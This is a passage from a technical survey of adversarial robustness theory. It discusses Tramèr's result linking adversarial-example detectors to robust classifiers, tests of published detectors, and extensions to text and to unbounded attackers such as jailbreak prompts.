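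Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, predict that robust accuracy at ε = 8 will level off near 90%, even with unlimited data and computing power. In a small study, they estimated that people would also get only about 90% of attacked images right, because the other 10% no longer fit their original labels. A detector with 95% robust accuracy at ε = 16 would therefore imply a classifier that is more accurate than people at ε = 8.

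### Fourteen published detectors

Tramèr applied the test to 14 published detectors. Where a paper did not report robust accuracy with detection, he added the false positive rate, the share of attacks missed and the classifier's error on clean images, then subtracted the total from 100%. This can count the same image twice, so it tends to understate the claimed robust accuracy. Even so, the claims for 12 of the 14 detectors implied classifiers much more robust than the state of the art.

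At least three of the 14 came from work on density estimates: Feinman and colleagues' kernel density detector, Lee and colleagues' Mahalanobis detector, and Li and colleagues' detectors for generative classifiers. Only some of Li and colleagues' detectors measured density. The table shows results for all three on CIFAR-10, along with one of the two exceptions, the noise test on logits.

| Detector | Limit on the attack | Implied robust accuracy at half the limit | Best classifier at half the limit, 2022 |
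|---|---|---|---|
| Feinman and colleagues | Euclidean distance 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
| Lee and colleagues | ε = 20 | 81% | 59% |
| Li and colleagues | ε = 26 | 80% | 44% |
| Noise test | ε = 8 | 66% | 79% |

Two of these claims still exceed the record. Lee and colleagues' result implies 81% robust accuracy at ε = 10, and Li and colleagues' implies 80% at ε = 13, while the best model on the leaderboard reaches 75.28% at the easier limit of ε = 8.

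Most of the 14 papers had tested only fixed attacks, and Tramèr treated those results as estimates of the worst case, though some of the researchers may not have meant to claim that much. A few had tested adaptive attacks and still reported implausibly good results. One detector on MNIST reportedly missed at most 5% of adaptive attacks with changes of Euclidean length up to 8.9, at a false positive rate of up to 20%. A distance of 8.9 is greater than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker could have replaced the digit with that image.

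Passing the test is weak evidence that a detector works. The noise test's claim was modest enough to pass, but Tramèr and colleagues had already broken that detector.

### Certified detectors

Certified defences come with a proof, so weak attacks can't inflate their figures. In Tramèr's comparison, a certified detector had 37% robust accuracy with detection at ε = 8, and the best certified classifier had 39% robust accuracy at ε = 4. Doubling both limits gave 32% and 33%. The detector therefore matched almost exactly what the converse guarantees, using a practical amount of computation.

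The match supports the idea that letting a model reject inputs about doubles the ε it can withstand. But Tramèr warns that the reduction means less here, because unlimited computation clearly helps with certification. With enough time, a defender could certify any classifier by checking every permitted image.

### What computation could change

The theorem does not rule out detection, and it allows detectors to withstand changes twice as large as classifiers can. It also does not prove that a practical detector implies a practical classifier. How useful it is for testing published claims depends on whether a classifier could become much more robust by using an enormous amount of computation on each image.

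Tramèr doubts that extra computation would make classifiers much more robust. Adversarial training can reach 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images, so classifiers seem to lack data rather than computing power. The classifier in the theorem also does its extra work only after training, which should help less than unlimited training would. Bartoldson and colleagues complicate the first point by estimating that matching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations even with unlimited data. However, their estimate is for computation during training, so it doesn't show that extra work afterwards would help.

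Evidence is mixed on whether extra computation after training makes a defence more robust. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) cites a 2022 re-evaluation of defences that do extra computation on each input. Under adaptive attacks, none did better than an ordinary fixed defence, although all needed more computation to run. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss also prove that extra computation can help on a task they designed. Each question in the task records how far a long calculation has got, and a valid answer has to carry the calculation further. An attacker can feed a published model its own answers until it fails, then use encryption to disguise the question it failed on. A defender who continues the calculation after seeing the question can still answer. The proof relies on cryptographic assumptions, and the task is very different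 from image recognition.

Detection can also be far easier than the theorem implies if attackers have limited computing power. Suppose each photograph arrives with a 256-bit cryptographic checksum that the attacker can't change. A detector that checks the photograph against its checksum would catch any alteration an attacker could realistically make. But at ε = 8 there are $17^{3072}$ permitted images and only $2^{256}$ checksums, so about $2^{12300}$ altered images should match the original checksum, and some of them almost certainly fool the classifier. Under the theorem, this detector fails because it would accept those adversarial inputs, even though nobody could find them. Density models offer no comparable protection, since their gradients help the attacker find such inputs.

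### When rejection has a cost

Robust accuracy with detection does not penalise a detector for rejecting an altered image, however small the change. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, argue that this can make a detector look more useful than it is. For example, if a self-driving car rejects a slightly marked speed-limit sign, someone may have to take over. They examined an MNIST detector that rejected only 1.8% of clean digits and had 75.5% robust accuracy with detection, for changes of up to 0.4 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. Yet for 99.3% of the digits, some change of 0.02 or less per pixel was enough to make it reject the image.

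They propose counting a rejection as an error if the change is no larger than αε, for some α between 0 and 1. For problems with two classes, they extend Tramèr's converse to this measure. A detector that rejects images within δε of the decision boundary has an error no higher than the original classifier's robust error at

$$\max\{(\alpha+\delta)\,\varepsilon,\; (1-\delta)\,\varepsilon\}.$$

The best choice is δ = (1 − α)/2, which makes this distance (1 + α)ε/2. If rejecting a changed input never counts as an error, α is 0 and the distance is ε/2, as in Tramèr's result. If rejecting inputs changed by up to half of ε counts as an error, the defender needs a classifier that is robust at three quarters of ε. The advantage disappears when every rejection counts as an error. Chen and colleagues also prove that the bound can't be improved in general.

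Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Two Heads are Better than One*, use the converse to design a defence. Their system can reject images and, unlike a detector fixed in advance, adjusts itself to the unlabelled images it receives. In theory, if the classes are far enough apart for adjustment alone to withstand changes of ε, adding rejection allows the system to withstand changes of 3ε, although the procedure may fail to find a suitable classifier. The system scored 73.9% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, compared with 66.6% for the best earlier classifier. Part of that gain comes from easier scoring, since the system gets credit for rejecting altered images. By Tramèr's rule of thumb, 73.9% with rejection at ε = 8 is comparable to 73.9% without it at ε = 4, where classifiers had already reached 79%.

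### Text and attackers without a limit

The main theorem holds for any measure of distance that satisfies the triangle inequality. Tramèr gives adversarial patches, which alter one small area of an image, as an example that doesn't meet this condition. Two patches in opposite corners are each a small change, but no single small patch could make both changes.

The theorem does apply when distance is the number of changed words in a text. If a detector withstands any four substitutions, there is a classifier that withstands any two. But this distance ignores meaning, so changing "now" to "not" counts as one substitution. Allowing only near-synonyms solves that problem. However, the proof combines two permitted changes, and two steps can lead from "smart" to "sharp" to "harsh". A detector would therefore have to withstand synonyms of synonyms before the theorem implied anything about a classifier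 that faces ordinary synonyms. Testing it on only one step per word does not show that it can.

Jailbreaks usually have no limit on input changes to halve, because the attacker can write any prompt. Detecting and classifying also become largely the same task. A filter can reject an altered photograph without knowing what it shows, but rejecting a harmful request already classifies it correctly.

Other theoretical work allows attackers to submit any input. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) describes Rejectron, an algorithm that receives labelled training examples together with the new inputs. It looks for a second classifier that agrees with the original on the training data but disagrees with it on many of the new inputs, and uses those disagreements to decide which inputs to reject. Palumbo and colleagues report that this approach has strong guarantees for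 some problems but performed poorly with deep networks under strong attacks.

Gluch and colleagues state that Tramèr's reduction does not apply to their setting, where inputs are arbitrary and both sides have limited computing power. They prove a different result for classification, in which one side has roughly the square of the other's resources. Every task learnable within those resources has either an attack that fools all weaker defenders with inputs they can't tell from natural ones, or a defence that withstands all weaker attackers. The proof relies on each input having one correct label, so that two different answers reveal a mistake. A chatbot's prompt can have many good answers, and whether a similar result holds for chatbots is an open question. They also cite a 2025 result that, for some language models, there are adversarial prompts that no efficient filter can tell from harmless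 ones.
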